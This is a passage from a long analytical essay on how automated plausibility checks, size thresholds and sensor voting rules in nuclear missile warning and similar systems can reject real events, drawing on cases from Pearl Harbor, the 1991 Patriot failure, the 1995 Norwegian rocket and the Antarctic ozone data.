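Suppose a programmer had set a minimum of 50 missiles, below which the system would treat a warning as false:

| Alarm | Missiles shown | Would the minimum have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | About 1,400 | No |
| 28 May 1980 | 2,020 at one post, 9,000 at another | No |
| 3 June 1980 | 2, then 200, later 2,020 | For 18 seconds |
| 6 June 1980 | 2,000, 6 and 2,020 at different posts | At one post out of three |
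| 26 September 1983 | 5 | Yes |
| 25 January 1995 | 1 | Yes |

A check on attack size would have stopped Petrov's alarm but not the 1979 alarm, because the exercise data behind the latter simulated an attack of a realistic size. The U.S. Space Force describes the exercise as a World War III simulation with hundreds of artificial launch messages. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded an explanation in which Defense Secretary Brown told Carter that NORAD's staff could not immediately identify the data as spurious and responded as they would to a mass raid.

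A maximum plausible count would have helped a little, because the alarm of 28 May 1980 showed 9,000 missiles, several times the number of long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. Checking how fast the count rose might have helped more, since *3/6 June False Indications* lists a "sudden display of large missile counts" among the features common to that year's alarms. But a rule against sudden jumps could also reject a real attack if the attacker fired many missiles at once, and it would not catch a well-written exercise scenario.

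Large false attacks have a different weakness, because other sensors should detect a real attack of that size. Brown wrote that within a minute of the 1979 alarm, officials at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced. NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine missiles, but the radars were working normally and detected none. Working radars might miss one missile, but not 200. Size checks and dual phenomenology therefore complement each other fairly well, because size checks catch alarms that look too small and dual phenomenology catches large alarms that exist only in a computer.

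The count is also unreliable at first, because a real attack of 1,000 missiles may begin with one on the screen. Petrov's computer reported one launch and then several more over a few minutes, and he could not have known that the fifth would be the last. A size check has to wait for the count to develop, but in Blair's timeline crews state their confidence by minute four. Gaps in coverage cause a similar problem, since a large attack from an unmonitored part of the ocean will appear small or not appear at all.

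American crews seem to have dismissed launches mainly because of their direction, not because there were few missiles. Brown told Carter in 1980 that duty officers quickly dismissed 50 to 60 Soviet test launches a year, largely because the tracks pointed in harmless directions. A small number of missiles did not reassure them when the direction looked threatening. Odom reported that the conference over the Soviet training launches of March 1980 ended only after five minutes, once officers had worked out that the missiles would land in Kamchatka.

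### One rocket from Norway

The 1995 alarm is the hardest case for the size check because the single object was real, two kinds of sensor could in principle have detected it, and an enemy could plausibly have had a military reason to send just one.

Norwegian scientists had launched 607 research rockets since 1962, according to the Nuclear Museum in New Mexico. On 21 December 1994 they asked their foreign ministry to notify neighbouring countries of another. The launch window ran from 15 January to 10 February 1995. The rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII built to study the Northern Lights, was much bigger than the earlier ones and about the size of an American Trident II missile. It took off northward from the island of Andøya early on 25 January, and the Russian warning radar near Olenegorsk, on the Kola Peninsula, detected it.

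Forden and colleagues explain why the radar's computers would have taken the rocket for a Trident. The lower two stages fell away before they rose high enough for the radar to see. The third burned out below the radar's horizon but coasted up into view, where it trailed the rocket much as a Trident's discarded first stage would. The fourth stage then matched a Trident's second stage in speed and altitude. The rocket also shed its nose cone at about the right height, 79 km according to the flight plan that Postol reproduces. A plausibility check based on physics would therefore have confirmed the mistaken identification. Forden and colleagues think it nearly certain that the radar computers were programmed to sound an alarm at exactly these signs.

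Seeing only one missile would not be reassuring, because one missile could hide hundreds. A single Trident flying away from Russia would still make little sense as an attack on a city or a silo, but the rocket's path crossed the route that American ICBMs would take to Moscow. If it had carried a warhead and exploded high above that route, X-rays from the explosion would have ionised the air at altitudes of 60 to 80 km, and that layer would have absorbed the radar's signals. A radar searching the sky behind the explosion would have found nothing for tens of minutes. Postol illustrates the effect with a one-megaton explosion at 1,350 km, almost the height of the Black Brant's planned peak of 1,383 km. He also cites the American Starfish test of 1962, a 1.4-megaton explosion at about 400 km that lit the night sky over Honolulu, nearly 800 miles away.

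Russian satellites watching the American ICBM fields showed no launches, which probably did the most to convince Russian leaders that no attack was under way. The satellites could not rule out a submarine launch, however. This may be why, by later reports, the leaders tracked the rocket for about ten minutes, until it was near its peak, before ending the alert. A Trident salvo from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow in less time than that, so whether or not they meant to, the leaders waited longer than the most dangerous form of attack would have taken.

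Sources disagree about how close this came to a nuclear decision. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, gives the usual account, in which Russia put its strategic forces on high alert and aides handed nuclear briefcases to President Boris Yeltsin, his defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his. Podvig doubts it because he finds no disinterested, knowledgeable source who confirms that anyone activated the briefcases on 25 January, and some evidence that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin a day later. His 2000 article with Forden and Postol had described Yeltsin as directly involved.

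Other parts of the story were unreliable. On the day of the launch, the Russian news agency Interfax reported that missile defences had shot the rocket down. Norwegian officials were shocked, according to the Oslo Nuclear Project, a research group at the University of Oslo. Russia had no missile defences in the area, and Interfax withdrew the story about an hour later. The Independent, a British newspaper, judged at the time that the world had never been in real danger and pointed to Yeltsin's need to restore his authority during the war in Chechnya.

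Podvig's version seems better supported, since Yeltsin had an obvious motive to look decisive. But even in that version, a warning system raised an alarm over one object, and word of it reached a command center in Moscow.

Russian officials told Norway's ambassador that they had received the notice and passed it on. Podvig thinks the radar operators, and perhaps their command center, probably never got it, and the rocket's unusual size may also have misled them. Norway has since changed its notification procedures.

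### Who might send only a few missiles

Podvig's remark about five missiles referred to one pair of countries at one time. It would also hold for any attacker who wanted to destroy a large nuclear force, since that takes at least as many warheads as there are separate targets. Other attackers could have reasons to start with a small attack.

A country with a small arsenal can launch only a small attack. A warning showing five long-range missiles would be about what one should expect from North Korea, which could not send hundreds, and a warning showing 2,000 would be absurd. A size check would therefore need a different range of plausible attack sizes for each possible attacker, chosen from the launch point. If the missiles come from a submarine in the open ocean, crews may not know whose they are, and so may not know which range applies.

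A large nuclear power might also choose a limited strike, to destroy a few bases or to show resolve without inviting total retaliation. American planners have written limited options into their war plans since the 1970s. Forden and colleagues report that Russian experts have said their country's doctrine for launching under attack requires detecting a massive American strike, but some Western analysts think a smaller one would be enough.

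Attackers could aim at leaders instead of weapons. Five missiles were too few to disarm the Soviet Union but enough to level its capital, and Soviet planners feared this kind of strike enough to build Perimeter and several backup command centers. Hart and Goldwater similarly warned that submarine missiles could destroy many of the United States' ground-based sensors and command posts, leaving the country dependent mainly on aircraft that had taken off in time.

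The remaining case is the blinding shot that Russian officers may have feared in 1995. Unlike a limited strike, it would be followed by a larger attack, so a size check would reject the warning at the only time it was useful.

A real missile might also arrive because of an accident or an unauthorised launch. Podvig cites a former Soviet official, Gennady Khromov, for the view that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated against a single missile or even a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they would have thought it accidental. It is sensible to consider the size of an attack when deciding how to respond, but a lone missile can still be real. Officers who reported it as a false alarm would be wrong and would deprive people near the target of any warning.

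### When the attacker knows the threshold

Unlike a sunlit cloud that sets off a false alarm, an attacker can adapt to a rule. If a country treats any warning of fewer than 50 missiles as false, the best surprise attack against it is one of 49 missiles, the most it would dismiss.

The rule relies on the assumption that only 1% of real attacks would be small, but that figure applied to attackers who were free to choose any size. Attackers who know the rule may keep their attacks below its threshold. If half of them do, the likelihood ratio for a small display becomes 0.5 ÷ 0.43, or about 1.2, so a display of five missiles would count slightly in favour of an attack. In the crisis example, taking the number of missiles into account would raise the probability of an attack to 85%.

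However, an attacker who wants to stay below the threshold has to launch fewer missiles. Forty-nine missiles do much less damage than 1,000, so a country that can survive 49 and still retaliate gives up fairly little by ignoring them. The strongest defence of the size check therefore depends more on the consequences of being wrong than on the belief that small attacks never happen.

### The cost of waiting

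Launching on a warning makes sense only if

p × B > (1 − p) × C

where p is the probability that the attack is real, B is what the country would lose by waiting if it is, and C is the harm of launching when nobody has attacked. The country should launch only if p is above C ÷ (B + C). When B is small, the required probability is close to 100%.

Missiles launched in retaliation do not stop the incoming warheads, so B consists mainly of the weapons a country would otherwise lose the chance to use. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, pointed out that this loss would be small for the United States. Even if Russia had destroyed all 450 American ICBMs, the submarines would still have had about 1,050 warheads, with a combined yield about 14,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. He thought it absurd to believe that 1,500 warheads would deter Russia but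 1,050 would not.

Suppose five missiles arrive with three warheads each, and each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. On average, they would destroy 12 silos. Suppose also that planners consider losing their whole nuclear force exactly as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake.

| Country and attack | Share of its force lost by waiting | Probability needed to justify launching |
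|---|---|---|
| 450 silos and 1,050 submarine warheads, five missiles | 0.8% | 99% |
| Same country, all silos lost | 30% | 77% |
| 20 single-warhead silos and nothing else, five missiles | 60% | 63% |
| Any country left with no one able to order retaliation | 100% | 50% |

In the crisis example, the chance that the five missiles were real was 10%, 52% or 85%, depending on how often attackers start small. The country with submarines should wait in all three cases, so it doesn't need to guess the enemy's plans correctly, and an attacker gains little by gaming its threshold. The country with 20 silos should wait at 10% and 52% but not at 85%, so gaming is a serious concern for it. If the attack could permanently silence its leaders, it shouldn't wait at 52% either.

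The weighting in this example favors launching too much. A mistaken launch would kill enormous numbers of people and bring retaliation on the country that ordered it, which is surely worse than losing weapons. If planners count it as ten times worse, the last row rises from 50% to 91%. Launching may also achieve less than the table assumes. In 1979 Odom argued against the American option to launch under attack partly because the missiles would strike "empty Soviet silos", according to the National Security Archive.

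Soviet planners accepted much the same reasoning about waiting. Podvig reports that they expected only about 15% of their mobile launchers to survive an attack and calculated that those could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Because their plans relied on retaliation after the first explosions, they were under little pressure to believe a doubtful alarm.

The reply is weakest where a few missiles can do disproportionate damage. A limited strike could destroy a small arsenal, or a larger one concentrated at a few bases. Hidden submarines are no help if nobody who can send them orders survives. A blinding shot also makes the displayed size a poor guide to the losses that waiting could bring, because those include losses from the attack that may follow. A country with submarines is then in the second row of the table at worst, provided its communications survive.

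Governments can make it less dangerous to wait before responding to a warning by hardening silos, building backup command centers and keeping submarines at sea. A country can then be more sceptical of its sensors without taking a larger risk. These measures probably do more to make a size check safe than any refinement of its threshold.

### Fixed, secret and shifting thresholds

A fixed, public threshold is the easiest kind to program and test. Officers would know in advance what the system would do, and outsiders could criticise the number. It is also the easiest to exploit, because an attacker could stay just below it, so it suits only countries that could absorb an attack of that size.

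Keeping the number secret makes it harder for an attacker to know how many missiles would pass unnoticed. Governments already value this kind of doubt about when they would launch, and Russia's published conditions for nuclear use can be read as an example. The condition on ballistic missiles gives no minimum number, and the 2024 version added a condition on the "massive launch" of air and space weapons without defining "massive". Podvig thinks such statements may be meant to make an attacker's calculations less certain.

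Keeping the threshold secret gives little protection against the smallest attacks, though. An enemy who needs only one missile to blind a radar would stay under any useful threshold. Spies could also learn the threshold, and a government unaware of the leak would keep trusting a compromised rule.

A threshold that falls as tension rises follows Bayes' rule more closely than a fixed one. In the peacetime version of the worked example, two agreeing sensors give a 0.5% chance of an attack, and a display of only five missiles cuts it to about 0.01%. In the crisis version, the same display leaves a 10% chance, which deserves much more attention.

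But this kind of threshold would relax the check when a false alarm is most likely to lead to war. Petrov doubted the alarm despite the tension of autumn 1983, but a program that had lowered its minimum to five missiles because of that tension would have let the alarm through. Somebody also has to set the alert level, and an enemy planning a surprise attack would try to keep it low.

The Soviet system of grades avoids some of these problems because it reports the size of an attack without using it to suppress the warning. A "single target" can go to officers who look for a research rocket or a stray test, while a "massive launch" goes straight to the leadership, which Podvig thinks may have happened automatically. Leaders would then know that the warning showed only one missile, and they would decide whether to wait. The grade would still depend on what the sensors could see, so a shot meant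 to blind them would get the lowest grade.

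## When a check rejects something real and new

The Soviet grades left a lone missile visible to the officers on duty. Many automatic checks instead remove any reading outside what their designers expected. Engineers base those expectations on past readings and known physics, so the first real event of a new kind is likely to fall outside them.

A rule that rejects every strange reading can look excellent in testing, because years of trials might never include a real event of a kind nobody has seen. Suppose a sensor gives a faulty reading once in every 1,000 and picks up such an event once in every million. If both look equally strange, about 99.9% of the rule's rejections are correct, but it rejects every new event. Strangeness can't help distinguish the two, because it is as probable for a new event as for a fault, which is a likelihood ratio of 1 in Bayes' rule.

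Other evidence can distinguish a real event from a fault. Faults often move with the instrument and jump about without a pattern, as the random 2s in the missile counts of June 1980 did. A real event usually stays at one place in the world or moves across it in a way that physics allows. But someone has to look for that difference in the time available.

### The largest echo on the screen at Opana

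On the morning of 7 December 1941, two army privates, Joseph Lockard and George Elliott, were operating a mobile radar at Opana, on the north coast of Oahu in Hawaii. Lockard, who was watching the screen, later described the morning under oath in the Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Testimony of First Lt. Joseph Lockard, Signal Corps, United States Army*. Their shift ended at seven, but the truck to breakfast hadn't come, so they left the set on for Elliott, the newer man, to practice. At about 7:02 an echo appeared 136 miles out. It was so large that it looked to Lockard like a second "main pulse", the mark the radar's own transmission makes on the screen, and he suspected a fault. He found nothing wrong with the equipment and concluded that the echo was the largest group of aircraft he had ever seen on the set.

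Lockard handled the anomaly about as well as anyone could. He first suspected the instrument, tested it, and accepted the reading when he found no fault. Then he and Elliott telephoned the information center at Fort Shafter, where the staff who plotted aircraft had just left for breakfast.

Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, the officer who remained, testified about two weeks after the attack, in the Roberts Commission's *Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler, Air Corps, United States Army*. He recalled being told of a large number of aircraft, thinking for a moment, and answering, "Well, don't worry about it". He had heard a radio station on his way to work before four that morning and took it as a sign that B-17 bombers were flying in from the mainland. He also couldn't rule out Navy planes, because the Navy usually kept its movements secret. Tyler had seen the plotting board in operation only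 once before, and he told the commission that he had very little idea of his duties.

Lockard said the telephone call came a few minutes after seven, and Tyler said it came at about 7:20. Even Tyler's time was 35 minutes before bombs began to fall at 7:55, longer than an ICBM's entire flight.

Tyler's explanation was plausible. DocsTeach's *Radar Plot from Station Opana Pearl Harbor Hawaii*, a page for teachers, confirms that a group of B-17s was due that day from San Francisco. His mistake was to accept the friendly flight as the explanation without asking how many aircraft it contained, although Lockard testified that he had reported an unusually large number. Warning crews who compare detections with a list of planned launches could make the same mistake. In 1995 the Russian radar crew apparently never received notice of a harmless rocket, whereas in the Opana case Tyler correctly guessed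 that friendly planes were on their way and so dismissed a detection of the attacking ones.

*Bolt Out of the Blue*, a War on the Rocks article by a Navy officer and a scientist who manages research on nuclear detonation sensors, applies the story to nuclear warning. It argues that watch officers who think a surprise first strike improbable will look for harmless explanations, and that training encourages this because exercises nearly always start with rising political tension. The point about exercises is fair, but the officers' expectation is also accurate in peacetime, when almost every alarm is harmless. Training crews to expect an attack on a quiet day would make them more likely to mistake a harmless alarm for an attack.

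### A Patriot battery that looked in the wrong place

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A battery of Patriot interceptors on duty nearby did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) attributes the failure to a plausibility check based on physics.

When the Patriot's radar found an object that resembled a Scud, the computer predicted where a Scud would be at the next look and examined only that area, known as the range gate. It took the object to be a Scud if it appeared there and filtered it out otherwise. This is a sensible way to remove noise, which doesn't follow a missile's path, but it depends on an accurate prediction.

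The prediction needed the target's speed and the time of the last detection. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, which the computer converted into seconds with registers only 24 bits long. One-tenth has no exact form in binary, so the converted time fell short by a little under a millionth of a second for every second the system had been running. After 100 hours, the error was

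360,000 seconds × 0.00000095367 = 0.3433 seconds

The range gate shifted by the distance a Scud covers in that time, and GAO calculated the shift for several running times:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These shifts imply a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. GAO's text gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,700 metres per second, which would make the last shift about 575 metres. Either speed puts the Scud outside the gate, because Army officials said that the system lost its target once the gate had shifted by half its size, after about 20 hours. If 137 metres is half the gate's size, the gate was about 275 metres deep, and the Scud at Dhahran was about 550 metres beyond its edge.

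An error of a third of a second in a four-day count would have been harmless if it had affected both of the times the computer compared, because it would have cancelled in the subtraction. *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (Skeel, 1992) explains that the program contained a more accurate way of converting the time, but programmers had not inserted it at all of the half-dozen or so places that needed it. This incomplete improvement broke the check, because the computer subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one and the whole accumulated error remained.

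GAO says only that the battery could not track the Scud and so did not engage it, though people sometimes say the computer dismissed the missile as a false target. The result was the same, because when the computer found nothing in the range gate, it proceeded as if no missile were there.

Patriots had been firing at Scuds for weeks. The new condition was a battery that had been on for more than 100 hours, because engineers had designed the system to shoot down aircraft in Europe and to run for only a few hours in one place. On 11 February the Army received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours, but it considered the data untypical, and its officials never calculated how long a battery could run before the gate became useless. In a message on 21 February, they told users about "very long run times" without giving a number. Turning the system off and on would have reset the clock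 in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software arrived at Dhahran the day after the attack.

American commanders had also declined to attach data recorders because they thought the recorders might shut the system down. The drift was noticed only because the Israelis used them. Without a record of what a check rejects, nobody can tell whether the check is failing or the sky is empty.

### Low ozone over Antarctica

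The best-known story about anomaly rejection is at least half legend. In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen steeply every spring. NASA satellites had been measuring the same ozone for years. According to the story, NASA missed the discovery because its software had discarded the low readings as errors, and its scientists found them only after the British paper appeared.

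The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim tried to trace the story in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (IMS Bulletin, 1990). Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team, told him that the software flagged doubtful readings but never discarded anything. McPeters blamed the myth on a colleague who had not worked on the ozone data at the time and had answered a television interviewer's question wrongly.

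The flag had a sound purpose, because the satellite made about 50 million ozone measurements a year and a small share were certain to be bad. The software used 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere to convert raw readings into ozone amounts (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018, *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*). These profiles covered totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units, the standard measure of how much ozone lies overhead. Spring measurements over Antarctica in the 1950s had been around 300, according to NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency. The software flagged anything under 180 because it had no profile for so little ozone and nobody had ever reliably measured a total that low.

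NASA was processing data about nine months late, so the team did not reach the October 1983 readings until the following summer. (Bhartia and McPeters date this to June 1984, but McPeters had earlier given July.) The number of flags for low ozone jumped, and the team noticed within hours. It ruled out a failing instrument and then compared the satellite with an independent instrument on the ground, as a corroboration rule would require. The South Pole station had reported about 300 units, a normal value and nearly twice the satellite's.

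The South Pole station's figures were wrong because its operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths, and scientists withdrew the figures in 1986. They had disagreed with the satellite's, so the satellite team hesitated until October 1984, when new South Pole data agreed with the satellite. The team submitted a conference summary in December 1984, five months before the British paper appeared, and showed its map of the ozone hole in August 1985.

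The automatic flag worked, and the delay came from the second sensor. A trusted instrument of a different kind showed nothing unusual, and careful scientists gave it more weight than their own strange readings. If a missile warning center did the same during a real attack, dual phenomenology would cause it to miss the attack.

NASA's scientists have an obvious interest in this version, but the conference summary supports it. Gavin (2017) examined the summary in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, an essay on a climate science blog, and concluded that the cause was poor communication rather than blind trust in an algorithm. Shanklin had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm the low readings at Halley Bay. His letter went to a center that did not handle the satellite data, and Bhartia and McPeters found no record that anyone passed it to the people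 who did. The satellite team had not processed the data by then anyway.

In an oral history interview that a reader quotes below Gavin's essay, Farman claimed that the software had been flagging about 70% of the October data and that nobody was looking. He thought anyone with sense would have set up a message reporting how much data the software had set aside. According to NASA, the jump in flags caught the team's attention. Farman and NASA disagree about whether anyone was watching, but both treat the number of rejected readings as the important signal.

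In *Discovering the ozone hole*, Kleespies (2015) recalls an even earlier hint. As a NASA contractor in 1978, he plotted where the algorithm had failed on satellite data from 1970 and 1971, and the failures were mostly over the Antarctic. The senior scientists discussed his plot for most of an hour without resolving the matter. He regards the plot as an early indicator of ozone loss, but that may overstate its significance, since Bhartia and McPeters say that values around 200 had appeared over Antarctica from the start of the satellite record. The cluster could also have come from an instrument problem, because satellite readings are noisier where the sun is low, as it is near the poles.

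### Weapons that do not fly like ballistic missiles

The rules for missile warning assume that a missile will produce a bright rocket plume for a few minutes, then follow a high, predictable arc to a calculable point. Several kinds of weapon violate at least one of these assumptions. *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2020), from the Washington research institute CSIS, noted that new forms of strategic attack might elude traditional warning systems.

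A rule based on the cue that exposed the moon alarm of 1960, the lack of impact predictions, might reject a real glide vehicle. The vehicle rides up on a rocket, so infrared satellites can detect its launch, but it then separates and glides through the upper atmosphere, where it can turn. Because it flies low, the curve of the Earth hides it from radar for longer. A radar at sea level can detect an object at an altitude of 1,200 km, roughly the top of an ICBM's arc, from about 3,600 km away. It can detect an object gliding at 50 km from only about 800 km away, a distance that a glider moving at 5 km per second crosses in less than three minutes. The glider's predicted point of impact also moves whenever it turns.

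Cruise missiles are small aircraft with jet engines, so they make no large rocket plume for warning satellites to detect. A cruise missile flying at 100 metres comes over a sea-level radar's horizon only about 36 km away, which is less than two and a half minutes' flight at airliner speed. A rule that requires both infrared and radar evidence would always reject the missile, even if the radar tracked it perfectly.

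Orbital weapons violate the assumption about direction. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system that could put a warhead into low orbit and bring it down on the United States from the south, avoiding the radars that watched the northern routes. The launch would look much like a satellite launch, which is routine.

| Weapon | What a ballistic rule expects | What the crew might have instead |
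|---|---|---|
| Glide vehicle | Radar confirmation in mid-flight and a stable impact point | A real launch that radar doesn't confirm until the last minutes |
| Cruise missile | A rocket plume | A short radar track and no infrared evidence |
| Orbital weapon | An approach over the northern routes | An apparent satellite launch, then nothing |

In each case the crew would see one kind of evidence without the other, as in most false alarms. The old rules would still work for an attack on hundreds of missile silos, if it came mostly from ballistic missiles. They would work much less well for a few gliders or cruise missiles sent to blind radars or kill leaders, and a size check also misses these small attacks.

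Better sensors would help. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, expect that large groups of small satellites in low orbit could replace the few warning satellites in high orbit, and they welcome this mainly because a large group is harder to destroy. Low satellites are also better placed to detect gliders, which are dimmer than rocket plumes, because a satellite 1,000 km from a source receives about 1,300 times as much of its light as one 36,000 km away. But new sensors start with no recorded missile signatures, and the comparison with earlier launches that Hart and Goldwater described in 1980 relied on years of them. For some of these weapons, there must be few recorded signatures from any sensor.

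### Teaching a program to notice what it has never seen

In machine learning, out-of-distribution detection means recognising that an input is unlike the data a program was trained on. For example, a program trained on past launches and sunlit clouds should flag a reading that resembles neither. In open-set recognition, the program must also sort familiar readings into the right classes and label everything else "unknown".

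In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied whether a program can learn to detect unfamiliar data from familiar examples alone. They call the task learnable if, with enough examples, the program's error gets as close as desired to the lowest possible error, whatever the unfamiliar data are. They proved that the task is not learnable in several general settings, including ones where familiar and unfamiliar data overlap.

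Suppose sunlit clouds have a brightness between 0 and 10, and a program has seen thousands of them. If a new weapon has a brightness of 100, any cutoff between 10 and 100 separates the two perfectly. If the weapon's brightness is 9, it overlaps with the clouds, and the best cutoff may be just below 9, which would also flag the brightest clouds. The program can't learn which weapon is coming from pictures of clouds, however many it studies.

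Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which the task is learnable, and all of them limit what the data can look like. A program can therefore do well against unfamiliar events that its designers have roughly anticipated. But nobody can guarantee that it will handle every new event, and an enemy designing a weapon has some choice about which side of the cutoff the weapon falls on.

The rate of unnecessary flags matters too. Researchers often set a program to catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs and then report what share of familiar ones it flags by mistake. If that share were only 5%, and American officers had used the program on the 2,228 detections that led to conferences in the first half of 1980, it would have flagged about 111 harmless ones, or about four a week. There might have been no new event among them.

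Even a perfect score on such tests would not show that a program can tell a broken sensor from an unfamiliar weapon, which is the distinction a warning crew most needs. Both are out of distribution, so a program can pass by flagging both without separating them. NASA's ozone software was in effect a successful detector of this kind, since it flagged the low readings as soon as the team processed them, but deciding whether they were errors took about four more months. Standard tests usually use photographs, and their unfamiliar inputs are pictures of other objects rather than camera faults, so high scores are weak evidence that a program can tell a fault from something new. No public test seems to use missile warning data.

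Engineers could narrow the gap by training the program on faults too. McPeters listed common ones for the ozone satellite, such as errors in encoding and transmission, which a program could learn to recognise. The program would then have a specific reason to doubt any reading that matched a known fault, and it would send readings that matched neither a known fault nor a known event to a person. But that person would receive new faults as well as new events, and even a known fault can slip through, as happened with NORAD's software trap in June 1980.

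### Reject it, flag it, or show it to somebody

Designers have roughly three choices for a reading that a program doesn't recognise.

| Choice | Example | Cost in time | What happens to a real but new event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject it silently | The Patriot's range gate | None | The system loses it and nobody knows |
| Keep it and flag it | NASA's ozone software | However long it takes to explain the flag | It survives but doesn't count as a warning yet |
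| Show a person the raw data | Lockard at his screen | A trained person's attention for several minutes | It depends on that person, and on whom he or she has to convince |

Systems that must react in seconds use silent rejection because it is the only choice that takes no time. A Patriot crew facing a Scud could not have stopped to study each discarded echo. But such a check can fail for hours without anyone noticing. It can also disable a warning, as in 2009, when an Air France airliner lost its stall warning because its computers treated very low speed readings as invalid. A simple remedy would be to keep a running count of rejections, which takes no time during an attack. A sudden rise would show that either the instrument or what it measures had changed.

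Keeping rejected data is harder for satellites than for ground equipment. The Defense Support Program satellites sent only about half a percent of their data to the ground, so their crews could not have reexamined the rest the way NASA reexamined its flagged ozone readings. Limited transmission capacity is probably a weaker reason to discard so much data now. Fetter and Sankaran note that an Iridium communications satellite of the late 1990s could carry 10 megabits per second, while a current Starlink satellite carries 20 gigabits per second, 2,000 times as much.

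Flags take up little of crews' time in peacetime. If each of the 111 flags in the example above took 3.5 minutes to resolve, the average that Barrett and colleagues used for NORAD's conferences, crews would spend about six and a half hours on them in half a year. During an attack, 3.5 minutes would be too long, because in Blair's timeline crews must state their confidence three minutes after the first detection. Operators may also learn to ignore flags that are nearly always false, but experiments would need to test this.

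Raw data are most useful to someone who knows what normal looks like. Lockard had worked with the radar since August and could compare the echo with everything he had seen on it. Tyler had only a description over the telephone and almost no experience, so the evidence was less convincing to him. Showing raw data to an operator therefore achieves little if the person deciding hears only a summary. Sending the picture with the report would help, but senior officers would need training to read it, and a president with seven minutes to decide could not be expected to interpret it.

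A system that reports nothing until several sensors agree also rejects detections silently. War on the Rocks calls this the "silent sensor syndrome", a term it attributes to insiders in the American program for detecting nuclear explosions. A system could instead report every detection along with the number of sensors that agreed, so that the people who must act on it can see the doubt.

Some readings will still be unexplained when time runs out. Crews in Blair's timeline report no, medium or high confidence, and "no confidence" could mean either that they have found a harmless cause or that they don't recognise what they are seeing. A fourth answer, "unexplained", would separate the two without taking longer. It need not make a mistaken launch more likely. In the earlier calculation, a country with warheads on hidden submarines needed at least a 77% chance that an attack was real before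 launching made sense, and a reading nobody can identify would rarely justify that much confidence. Its leaders could move to safety and alert their forces while they waited. Waiting is riskier for a country with 20 silos and no submarines, and for its leaders an unexplained reading might be the most dangerous report.

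## Accident reports on voting and plausibility checks in aircraft and plants

Refineries, chemical plants and airliners also depend on sensors that sometimes disagree. Their computers may have only seconds to choose between the sensors, using rules written by engineers. When a rule contributes to an accident, investigators usually publish how it worked, so accident records are much fuller than those of the nuclear false alarms.

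### How plants count votes

Many hazardous plants have an automatic system that shuts the process down if, for example, the pressure in a vessel climbs too high. Its pressure sensor can miss a real rise or shut the plant down needlessly, which engineers call a spurious trip. Extra sensors help with one problem or both, depending on the voting logic, the rule that sets how many sensors must agree before the system acts.

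Under a "one out of two" rule, either sensor can shut the plant down. Under "two out of two", both must signal for a shutdown, as in dual phenomenology. Under "two out of three", signals from any two sensors are enough.

Engineers compare these rules with standard approximate formulas, which need five numbers:

- λD is the rate at which a sensor develops a hidden fault that would stop it from registering danger.
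- T is the time between the tests that find hidden faults.
- λS is the rate at which a sensor wrongly calls for a shutdown.
- R is the time crews need to repair a sensor that has done so.
- β is the share of failures that are common-cause.

| Rule | Chance of failing to act when needed | Rate of spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | λD × T ÷ 2 | λS |
| One out of two | [(1 − β) × λD × T]² ÷ 3 + β × λD × T ÷ 2 | 2 × (1 − β) × λS + β × λS |
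| Two out of two | (1 − β) × λD × T + β × λD × T ÷ 2 | 2 × [(1 − β) × λS]² × R + β × λS |
| Two out of three | [(1 − β) × λD × T]² + β × λD × T ÷ 2 | 6 × [(1 − β) × λS]² × R + β × λS |

A hidden fault can begin at any moment between two tests, so on average it lasts half the interval, which gives λD × T ÷ 2. The terms containing only β look like the formulas for a single sensor because a common-cause failure makes several sensors behave like one. The rest of the two-out-of-two spurious rate is the earlier formula for chance overlaps, applied to two identical sensors.

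Suppose that each sensor develops a hidden fault once in 50 years and wrongly calls for a shutdown once in ten. Crews test it every year and repair it within a day, and 5% of failures are common-cause. (For sensors, engineers usually assume something between 1% and 10%.)

| Rule | Fails to act | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 time in 100 | Every 10 years |
| One out of two | 1 time in 1,600 | Every 5 years |
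| Two out of two | 1 time in 51 | Every 200 years |
| Two out of three | 1 time in 1,200 | Every 190 years |

Two-out-of-three voting is so common because it is nearly the best on both counts. But common-cause failures produce about 97% of its spurious trips. If the sensors were fully independent, it would trip spuriously only about once in 6,000 years.

A two-out-of-two rule fails to act about twice as often as a single sensor, so it suits plants where an unnecessary shutdown is dangerous or very expensive. Dual phenomenology has the same weakness, which designers accept because a false nuclear alarm could be much worse than any unnecessary shutdown. According to Blair, NORAD gave equal weight to three kinds of evidence, which amounts to a two-out-of-three rule.

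Aircraft sensors report numbers rather than a yes or a no, so designers must also decide how far apart two readings can be before they count as disagreeing, and which value the computer should then use. Such decisions were central to four well-documented accidents, all involving the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.

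### Two frozen sensors and one that worked

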